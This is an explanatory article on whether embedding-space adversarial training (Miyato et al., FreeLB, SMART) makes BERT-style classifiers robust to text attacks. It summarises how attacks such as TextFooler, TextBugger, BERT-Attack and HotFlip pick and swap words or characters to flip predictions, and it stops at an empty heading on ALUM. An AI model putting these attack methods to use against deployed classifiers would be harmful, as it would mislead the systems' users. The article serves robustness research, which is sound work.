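# Whether embedding-space adversarial fine-tuning makes language models robust to discrete attacks

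## Text attacks, token embeddings and what robustness means

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each example to raise the network's error, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. With images, the algorithm slightly changes many pixels. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, because a writer can only keep a word or replace it. Researchers therefore alter the vectors of numbers that a language model looks up for each word, a method called embedding-space adversarial training. FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT are versions of it for fine-tuning BERT and similar models. Their developers mostly reported higher scores on ordinary benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether the models also withstand attacks that rewrite the text.

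### From a film review to a label

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for attacking language models, opens with the film review "Perfect performance by the actor". A classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, labels the review positive with 99 percent confidence.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how a model turns text into a label. The program first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. It then puts a special marker token in front. The model looks up each token's embedding, which is its row in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In the smaller version of BERT, each row holds 768 numbers. The model adds two more vectors to the embedding, one for the token's position and one for whether it belongs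 to the first or second sentence of a pair. Twelve layers of computation then mix information between the tokens. A small final layer uses the marker's output vector to compute a probability for each label. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, including the embedding table, on labeled examples.

The embedding table contains about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space. The model receives any text as a sequence of these points, so no text can produce an input between them.

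Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" gives "Spotless performance by the actor", which is the same praise to any reader, but the classifier labels it negative with 100 percent confidence after rounding. The embedding row or rows for "spotless" replace the row for "perfect", so the input jumps from one point in the embedding table to another.

### What a text attacker may do

A threat model states what an attacker may change and what counts as success. In the discrete threat model, the attacker changes only the text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) sorts these edits by size, from single characters (a typo, a stray space) through words to whole sentences. Much of the evidence on embedding-space training concerns word replacement.

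An edit succeeds when it changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong without changing what the right answer is. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires that the classifier label the original and edited texts differently and that a similarity score between them stay above a set minimum. The score usually comes from a separate model that turns each text into a vector and compares the two vectors, and it only approximates a human reader's judgment. Without the similarity condition, an attacker could simply replace a positive review with a negative one. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show an attack turning a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and a reader might well do the same.

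Experimenters also limit how many words an attacker can change. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) allows changes to at most 10 percent of the words in a long film review and 30 percent in a short news item. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the resulting label and confidence, whereas a white-box attacker can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients.

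Even a short text leaves a great many options. If each word of the five-word review had 50 permitted replacements, there would be 51⁵ versions of it, about 345 million. Attacks therefore search greedily, changing the most influential words first. Three of them recur in the experiments on embedding-space training:

- TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to see how far the classifier's confidence moves. It then replaces words in that order with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, subject to the similarity check.
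- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, tries five edits on each important word: a space inside it, a missing letter, two swapped letters, a look-alike or neighbouring character, or a word of similar meaning. It keeps whichever edit lowers the confidence most.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, takes its replacements from BERT itself, which proposes words that fit the surrounding sentence.

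Most of the accuracy drop that TextFooler causes comes from its choice of which words to replace. On short film reviews, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same number of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent. A model can therefore handle random rewording fairly well and still fail against an attacker who looks for its weak points.

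### What an embedding attacker may do

In the embedding threat model, the attacker shifts the token embeddings directly and leaves the text unchanged. X is the matrix of embeddings for one text, with one row per token, and δ is a matrix of the same shape that holds the shifts. The model computes its prediction from X + δ. The attacker may choose any δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation radius. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) measures size by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The limit therefore applies to the text as a whole, and the attacker can shift one token by ε or each of n tokens by ε/√n. The allowed values of X + δ form a ball around X.

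The embedding-space attacker is more or less hypothetical. Someone posting a film review can't access the inside of the classifier, and the shifted vectors almost never match rows of the embedding table, so there is usually no text to check for a change in meaning. Attacks instead keep ε small, on the assumption that a small shift preserves meaning. Whatever the value of ε, a shift also keeps the number of vectors fixed, whereas a misspelling can split one token into several.

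Zhu and colleagues nevertheless call the embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes no edit could produce. It can, but to be strictly stronger it must also be able to make every change that edits do produce, so the ball has to contain those changes. Suppose the embedding of "spotless" lies farther than ε from that of "perfect". A model could then resist every shift in the ball and still fail when "spotless" replaces "perfect". Much of the later dispute concerns this gap between robustness within the ball and robustness to edits.

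### Training against the worst shift

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training for image classifiers as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For token embeddings the objective reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

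In the formula, the model f, with parameters θ, receives the shifted embeddings X + δ of a text x and returns a probability for each label. The loss L compares that output with the correct label y. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 99 percent gives a loss of about 0.01 and 1 percent gives about 4.6. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful shift within the radius. E is the average of this loss over texts and labels drawn from the data distribution D, and the outer minimum means choosing the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

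As Mądry and colleagues point out, if the formula's inner maximum is small for some input, no allowed change can fool the model on that input. With two labels, "small" means below about 0.69, the loss at which the correct label's probability drops to one half. This guarantee covers only changes within the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues chose their set for images to roughly match what looks the same to the eye, but the ball around a token embedding has no such direct link to which texts read the same.

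No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient ascent, or PGD (the literature mostly says "descent", meaning the same steps on the negative of the loss). It starts from a small or random shift and repeats one step:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

Here g(δₜ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and it points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Dividing by its norm leaves only the direction, and α sets the length of the step. If the new shift is larger than ε, the projection Π shrinks it to ε; otherwise Π leaves it unchanged. After a few such steps, the training algorithm updates θ to lower the loss at the shifted point and moves on to the next batch of texts. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass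 through the network, and FreeLB also uses these passes to collect gradients for updating θ.

PGD finds a shift that raises the loss, but that shift is not guaranteed to be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the difference is small in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and all the runs ended at similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Their evidence comes from image networks and shifts inside the ball, so it does not cover an attacker who picks replacement words from a list.

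### Three measures of robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test texts that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to change each one, with texts it got wrong from the start counted as wrong. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and attackers normally attempt only the texts that the model first got right.

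Take 100 test texts and two invented models:

| | Correct before attack | Flipped by the attack | Correct after attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94 | 75 | 19 | 94% | 19% | 75/94 = 79.8% |
| Model B | 80 | 62 | 18 | 80% | 18% | 62/80 = 77.5% |

Model B has the better attack success rate but gets fewer texts right, both before and after the attack. A defence that damages ordinary performance can look good on success rate alone, so papers need to report accuracy before and after the attack as well. The denominator of the success rate also varies between papers. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, which would give Model A a success rate of 75 percent for the same attack.

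Model A is close to a real case. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5 percent on AG News, a set of news items in four topics. Its accuracy fell to 19.1 percent under TextFooler, 23.5 percent under TextBugger and 27.2 percent under BERT-Attack. On IMDB's longer film reviews, clean accuracy was 92.1 percent, and accuracy under the same three attacks was 10.3, 5.3 and 5.8 percent. The figures under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a greedy search can miss a permitted edit that would change the model's prediction.

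### The question and four answers to it

It is still an open question whether training on the worst shifts inside a ball around the token embeddings makes a model more accurate when an attacker changes real text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested embedding-space PGD alongside training on edited text, using models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. They judged that current forms of adversarial training for language models often fail to carry over from one attack to another.

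The oldest answer is that the method only regularises, meaning it keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow gave this answer when they brought the technique to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016). They described their training as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" because a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

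Li and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude from their benchmark that the training protects against word replacement if it searches a large enough region around each text, and that the usual search radius is too small.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that a ball-shaped region either leaves out some of the permitted replacements or includes much space that no replacement occupies. They propose training inside the convex hull of a word's replacements, the smallest convex region that contains all their embeddings.

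The fourth answer is that we can't yet determine from the existing tests whether the fine-tuning makes models robust. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's checks until human judges agreed that the edits kept the meaning, and its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent. If most of the "successful" edits in the standard tests change a text's meaning, then higher accuracy under those attacks may have little to do with robustness.

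## The origin of the method in semi-supervised text classification

Adversarial training came to text from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the vulnerability of image classifiers to their nearly linear behaviour. If a linear unit takes n pixel values as input and its weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the output increases that output by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both altered and ordinary images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent.

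With images, the technique worked both as a defence and as a regulariser. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow extended it to text purely as a regulariser, in a paper that first appeared in May 2016 and then at the ICLR conference in 2017. They worked mainly on semi-supervised classification, where only some of the training texts have labels.

### From pixels to embeddings

The simplest numerical form of a word is a one-hot vector. It has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's place and 0 elsewhere. Replacing a word turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so any two words are √2 apart, and "good" is as far from "decent" as from "Thursday". An image attack makes tiny changes to many numbers at once, but even the smallest change from one valid one-hot vector to another replaces the whole word.

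Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow therefore applied the shift to the embeddings instead of the one-hot vectors. Looking up an embedding means multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table, which gives a row of real numbers that can change by any amount.

Miyato and colleagues' classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, updates a running memory, and predicts the label from its state after the last word. Before training it on labels, they trained it to predict the next word in labeled and unlabeled texts. They took this step from *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015), which had cut an LSTM's error on IMDB film reviews from 13.5 to 7.24 percent with a pretraining task in which the network reproduced its input. On their conference poster, Miyato and colleagues call pretraining important to the method because a shift of a pretrained embedding can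 resemble a change in meaning. If the embeddings had random starting values, nearby ones would be unrelated in meaning.

### A fixed scale for the embeddings

Limiting the size of a shift has little effect if the embeddings can grow. If training multiplied the embedding table by 100 and divided the next layer's weights by 100, the network would classify every text exactly as before, but a shift of the same length would have a hundredth of its former effect. The adversarial loss would fall even though the classifier's output still changed just as much from one word to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues had run into this problem when they shifted the hidden layers of image networks. Training made the activations very large when nothing bounded them.

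To rule this out, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow replaced each embedding vₖ with a normalised one:

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training texts, and the squares and the division are computed separately for each coordinate. After normalisation, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Training can still move words relative to one another, but it cannot scale up all the embeddings together. On IMDB the embeddings had 256 coordinates, so their typical length was √256, or 16. A radius of 5 worked well there. It applies to the whole text and comes to about 0.3 per word if spread evenly over a review of average length (239 words). Normalisation did not itself improve accuracy. Without adversarial training, the error was 7.33 percent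 before normalisation and 7.39 percent after it.

### The one-step shift

To estimate the worst shift δ within the radius ε, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used the linear approximation from the image work:

$$L(X+\delta)\approx L(X)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_X L(X)$$

The product g·δ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry and adds up the results. L(X) does not depend on δ, so only this product matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can be no larger than ‖g‖‖δ‖, and hence no larger than ε‖g‖. It reaches that value when δ points in the same direction as g and has the full length ε:

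$$\delta_{\text{adv}}=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

For a gradient with only two entries, (3, 4), and a radius of 1, the formula gives the shift (0.6, 0.8), which is predicted to raise the loss by 5. The shift (0.8, −0.6) is just as long, but its predicted rise is zero.

This is the PGD step from the previous section, taken once from a zero shift with step length ε. It requires no search, only a gradient computed by backpropagation. Because the limit applies to the text as a whole, words with large gradients receive most of the shift. The training objective adds the loss at X + δ to the ordinary loss at X. When the algorithm updates the parameters, it treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on them. Earlier experiments with images had given better accuracy this way.

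### Training without labels

The loss in these formulas depends on the correct label, so the method so far needs labeled texts. Virtual adversarial training removes that requirement. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had developed it on images. It compares the model's prediction at the shifted point with the model's own prediction at the original point, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

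$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they separate. If a classifier gives a review a 90 percent chance of being positive and a shift lowers this to 60 percent, the divergence is about 0.23. The training algorithm searches for the shift that makes the divergence largest, then updates the parameters to reduce that divergence, and neither step requires knowing whether the review is positive.

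The linear approximation is no use for finding this shift. At δ = 0 the two predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues went on to the second-order term:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X+\delta)\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the divergence curves upward in each direction. The best shift of length ε lies along the direction of steepest curvature, the leading eigenvector of H. For an average IMDB review X has about 61,000 entries, so H would have nearly four billion. Power iteration avoids building it. Starting from a random vector d, one multiplies by H and rescales, over and over, and the vector turns toward the leading eigenvector. The product Hd is roughly proportional to the gradient of the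 divergence at a point slightly displaced along d, so each round needs only an ordinary gradient. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues found a single round sufficient, and the text version also uses one:

$$\delta_{\text{v-adv}}=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad g=\nabla_{d}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X+d)\big]$$

The computation takes at most three forward and backward passes. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues later put the figure at two in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They chose the word "virtual" because the adversarial direction comes from the model's current prediction, which may be wrong. A classifier that gave every text the same prediction would have a virtual adversarial loss of zero, so the objective must still include the ordinary loss on labeled texts.

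### Results on five datasets

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tested the method on film reviews (IMDB and single-sentence Rotten Tomatoes snippets), electronics reviews (Elec), news articles sorted into 55 topics (RCV1) and Wikipedia pages sorted into 14 categories (DBpedia). The baseline had the same pretraining and also used dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the embeddings during training. For each method and dataset, they tuned the dropout rate and, where it applied, the radius. The table gives error rates on ordinary test texts for the one-directional LSTM.

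| Dataset | Labeled training texts | Unlabeled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

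On IMDB, virtual adversarial training reduced the number of errors by a fifth, or about 370 reviews in a test set of 25,000. It matched the best earlier system, which used a more elaborate network that read each text in both directions and had an error rate of 5.94 percent.

The learning curves on IMDB suggest why the unlabeled texts helped. With labels only, adversarial training eventually overfitted, and its loss began to rise on both the original test reviews and shifted versions of them. A model can thus learn to resist shifts around its training texts without resisting them around new ones. Virtual adversarial training, which also used the 50,000 unlabeled reviews, kept both losses low.

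The exception is Rotten Tomatoes, where virtual adversarial training alone did worse than the baseline. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suspect that the loss on millions of unlabeled reviews outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 short labeled ones, so the model learned to keep its answers stable at the expense of accuracy. But the set-up may have caused this failure. When Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) reimplemented the method in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, also with unlabeled Amazon reviews, the error on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 17.36 to 14.26 percent.

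### Random noise as a control

To test whether any disturbance of the embeddings would work as well, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow replaced the computed shifts with random ones. On IMDB, random noise gave an error rate of 7.20 percent when applied to the labeled reviews and 6.78 percent when applied to both labeled and unlabeled reviews. Every adversarial variant had a lower error rate than either.

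Much of the difference arises because a random direction in high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, like the shift (0.8, −0.6) in the two-entry example. With 61,000 entries, a random shift typically changes the linearised loss by about 1/250 as much as the adversarial shift of the same length, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it.

Noise on labeled and unlabeled reviews together still achieved about two fifths of the improvement that virtual adversarial training did. Sato and colleagues found a similar pattern, with error rates of 7.05 percent for the baseline, 6.74 and 6.44 percent for the two kinds of noise, 6.12 percent for adversarial training and 5.69 percent for virtual adversarial training. The worst-case direction clearly adds something, but part of the gain comes from more ordinary smoothing. Later work offers several explanations for the rest of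 the gain.

### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Training also changed which words were close together in the embedding space. Next-word prediction places words close together if they can fill the same positions in a sentence, as "good" and "bad" nearly always can. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". With random noise it was sixth, with adversarial training 19th, and with virtual adversarial training 21st. The cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.361 to about 0.464, and "good" dropped from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad".

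Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow explain that adversarial training keeps a small change from inverting the meaning of a sentence. If the embeddings of "good" and "bad" are close together, a small shift moves one most of the way to the other, and the loss rises steeply. Moving the embeddings apart reduces that loss.

This is the less useful half of what one would want against text attacks. An attacker has to swap words of similar meaning, not "good" for "bad", so a defence would need similar words to lie close together or at least to lead to the same prediction. There is a hint of such closeness in the 15 nearest neighbours of "great", which lay at cosine distances of 0.159 to 0.331 after the two kinds of adversarial training, against 0.244 to 0.399 without them. But these are only a few common words, and no experiment tested replacing one word with another.

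### "No longer intended as a defense"

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow said they were not proposing a defence, because a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. A month earlier, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews by changing their text. Their algorithm used the gradient to pick a direction in embedding space, then substituted a dictionary word that lay roughly in that direction. Changing about nine words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the classifier get all 2,000 of its training reviews wrong. The algorithm did not check whether a review kept its meaning, and the classifier was weak, with a test accuracy of 78 percent. Still, the attack shows a limit to the argument about access, because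 an attacker who can edit only the text still changes the embeddings.

Sato and colleagues found direct evidence that the shifts do not correspond to words. They looked for the word whose direction best matched each computed shift. For "practise", in a sentence where the right word was "play", the best match was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY", and the shifts hardly pointed toward any real word. They then built a variant that combines only directions toward a word's ten nearest neighbours. Its error on IMDB was 6.08 percent, against 6.12 percent for unrestricted shifts, so restricting the directions to real words did not remove the gain in accuracy there. They too presented the training as a regulariser.

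*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) did test the method against real edits. It adapted the method to a character-level news classifier and attacked the classifier by using its gradients to choose which characters to change, as in "mood" to "mooP". The attack succeeded on 98.16 percent of texts after ordinary training, 87.43 percent after embedding-space training, and 69.32 percent after training on texts with flipped characters. If these rates count only texts that the model first classified correctly, accuracy under attack was about 2, 12 and 28 percent. Embedding-space training gave some protection, which the method's inventors had not claimed, but most attacks still succeeded. The comparison favours training on flipped characters, since the attack used the same kind of edit.

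## How FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT work

Between September 2019 and October 2020, four teams with members at Microsoft applied embedding-space training to BERT and its successors. These models have hundreds of millions of parameters but may be fine-tuned on only a few thousand labeled texts, so they easily overfit. FreeLB and SMART were designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, ALUM to improve both accuracy and robustness, and InfoBERT mainly to improve robustness.

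Most of the accuracy results come from GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks with a combined score out of 100. In MNLI and RTE, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE only 2,500. In CoLA, the model predicts whether a sentence is grammatical, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing. The teams started from BERT or RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on about ten times as much text.

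### FreeLB

Zhu and colleagues set aside "the security benefits of adversarial training" to study how it affects accuracy on new, unaltered examples. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy in image recognition, by up to 10 percent on one standard dataset and 15 percent on another. But it had improved text classifiers, and Zhu and colleagues wanted the same improvement for large pretrained models without too much computation.

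Most of the cost comes from PGD's extra passes through the network. Each backward pass can also deliver the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, but PGD uses only the one at the final shift. An earlier method for images, FreeAT, used them all by updating the parameters after every step. The trouble is that each shift then belongs to a slightly outdated version of the model. FreeLB (short for "free large-batch") keeps the parameters fixed until the end of the ascent. For each batch of texts, the algorithm works as follows:

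1. Draw a random shift δ₀ inside the ball of radius ε.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and compute two gradients in the same backward pass, one for the parameters and one for the shift.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the shift by a length α in the direction of its own gradient, and project it back into the ball if it has left.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K rounds, then update the parameters once with the total.

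This approximately minimises the following objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ \max_{\delta_t\in I_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right]$$

The region Iₜ contains the shifts that are no longer than ε and lie within αt of the random start. PGD training lowers the loss at one point near each text, while FreeLB lowers the average loss at K points along the ascent path. The effect is like training on a batch K times as large, hence the name. Zhu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect better accuracy, because a learning method that gives the same answer under T different transformations of its input can have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller than one that does not.

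FreeLB trains the model on the shifts δ₀ to δ_{K−1}, so the first shift is random noise and the last ascent step goes unused. With K = 2, half of the training signal comes from a random shift and half from a shift after one ascent step. The random shift is also long, typically about 0.58ε. In Zhu and colleagues' settings, it is longer than all the ascent steps that training uses combined on six of eight GLUE tasks. A random shift hardly changes the loss, so most of the increase in loss still comes from the ascent steps, but the search for a worst case is short.

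Dropout switches off a random part of the network at every pass, so each ascent step would increase the loss of a different network. FreeLB therefore draws one dropout mask per batch and keeps it for all K steps. On RTE, RoBERTa's median accuracy over five runs was 85.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1 percent with FreeLB and changing masks, and 88.1 percent with FreeLB and a fixed mask. The order was the same on CoLA and MRPC.

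Zhu and colleagues tuned the radius for each task. It ranged from 0.15 on RTE and QNLI (matching questions to passages) to 0.6 on the film-review task SST-2, with two or three steps, but was only 0.01 on WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles. In a text of 25 tokens, an evenly spread shift of length 0.6 moves each token by 0.12, and a shift of 0.15 moves each by 0.03. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues did not normalise the embeddings, so these radii are not comparable with the earlier radius of 5. Li and colleagues later widened the search in a variant, FreeLB++.

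On the GLUE test set, FreeLB raised the smaller BERT's score from 78.3 to 79.4. The large RoBERTa's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, but both figures come from ensembles, and Zhu and colleagues combined seven models for each task. Single models showed clearer gains on some tasks. On the development sets (labeled texts held out from training), ALBERT, a relative of BERT, rose from 71.4 to 73.1 on CoLA but only from 90.8 to 90.9 on MNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on difficult school science questions rose from 64.4 to 65.4 percent.

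### FreeLB's test inside the ball

Zhu and colleagues did measure one kind of robustness. For each text they estimated the largest increase in loss that a shift could cause:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)$$

They ran 2,000 steps of PGD per text, far more than in training. In a preliminary check, runs from 100 random starts had ended at almost the same loss, so the estimates are probably close to the true maximum. They kept only development texts that three RoBERTa models all classified correctly, one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, one with PGD and one with FreeLB. For each text, the radius began slightly above the training radius and shrank until a reference model withstood the attack. The table gives medians with the FreeLB model as the reference, along with the development scores of the same models.

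| Task | Texts compared | Result | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 227 | Loss increase | 0.00051 | 0.00047 | 0.00030 |
| | | Score | 86.7 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | 850 | Loss increase | 0.00061 | 0.01282 | 0.00014 |
| | | Score | 69.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| MRPC | 355 | Loss increase | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |
| | | Score | 91.7 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

FreeLB had the smallest median increase in loss on all three tasks. This was still true when the radii were set using the PGD model, which addresses the concern that the choice of reference favoured FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues also regard the increases as consistent with the scores, but the evidence for this is weaker. On MRPC, the ordinary model had the largest increase and the best score. On CoLA, the PGD model's loss rose 21 times as much as the ordinary model's, yet the PGD model scored higher.

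The typical increase is also tiny. On RTE, the ordinary model's median loss rose from about 0.0005 to roughly 0.001 under attack, which still gives the correct label a probability of about 99.9 percent. A typical text was therefore not at risk of misclassification inside this ball, even without adversarial training. Some texts were at risk, because the standard deviation of the ordinary model's increases was about 1.5, and an increase of that size is more than enough to change a prediction. FreeLB reduced the standard deviation to 0.16 at the same radii. The test did not replace any words, so it does not show whether the protected ball contains any edit an attacker would make.

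### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) designed *SMART* to prevent what they call aggressive fine-tuning, in which a large model adapts so strongly to a small dataset that it loses much of what it learned in pretraining. The method discourages the model's output from changing when its input shifts slightly, and from changing too much from one update to the next.

The first part adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

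$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X_i+\delta_i),\,f_\theta(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$\ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q]+\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]$$

This is virtual adversarial training with a symmetric divergence. If a shift lowers the probability of a positive review from 90 to 60 percent, ℓₛ is about 0.54. FreeLB penalizes wrong predictions on shifted inputs, while SMART penalizes predictions that differ from the one on the unshifted input, even if that one was wrong. The weight λ was 1, 3 or 5.

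SMART also uses a different norm from FreeLB. The max norm, ‖·‖∞, limits the change to each number in the embedding matrix separately, and Jiang and colleagues set the limit at 0.00001. In BERT-base, a 25-token text has 19,200 such numbers. If they all change by the full limit, the perturbation has a Frobenius norm of about 0.0014, around a hundredth of a FreeLB radius of 0.15.

SMART starts the search from small random noise, as virtual adversarial training does, and then takes one ascent step. The step size is 0.001, a hundred times the perturbation radius, so the projection removes most of the step. Any coordinate whose gradient is more than a few percent of the largest ends up at its limit, in the direction that increases the divergence. The result is close to the simplest attack on images, which moves every pixel by the same small amount.

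The second part is the proximal-point update. It adds another penalty, this time on unshifted texts:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X_i),\,f_{\tilde\theta_t}(X_i)\big)$$

F is the objective above, and the parameters marked with a tilde are a running average of the model's earlier parameters. Each update keeps 99 percent of the old average during the first tenth of training and 99.9 percent afterwards. The model can still change a lot over the course of training, but its predictions on the training texts have to change gradually. The average is essential because Jiang and colleagues approximate each minimisation with a single gradient update. If the penalty compared the model with its previous version, the two would be identical at the start of that update and the penalty would have no gradient.

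SMART raised the smaller BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5 to 85.6 percent and on RTE from 63.5 to 71.2 percent. A single large RoBERTa with SMART scored 88.4 on the GLUE test set. Jiang and colleagues reached 89.9 by combining SMART with joint training on several tasks, partly with ensembles and extra data. T5, the leading model at the time, scored 89.7 with about 30 times as many parameters.

Jiang and colleagues also removed each part in turn:

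| | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Full SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Without the shift penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Without the proximal update | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

On MNLI, most of the gain depends on the shift penalty. On RTE, the proximal update alone gives 7.3 points of the 7.7-point gain without shifting any embedding. The remaining 0.4 points amount to one example in a development set of about 276. Adversarial shifts therefore seem least necessary on RTE, the small dataset with the largest gain, which fits the view that the benefit comes from restraining the fine-tuning.

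Jiang and colleagues tested SMART's robustness only on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead language models. They did not test SMART models against attacks that change the input text.

### ALUM

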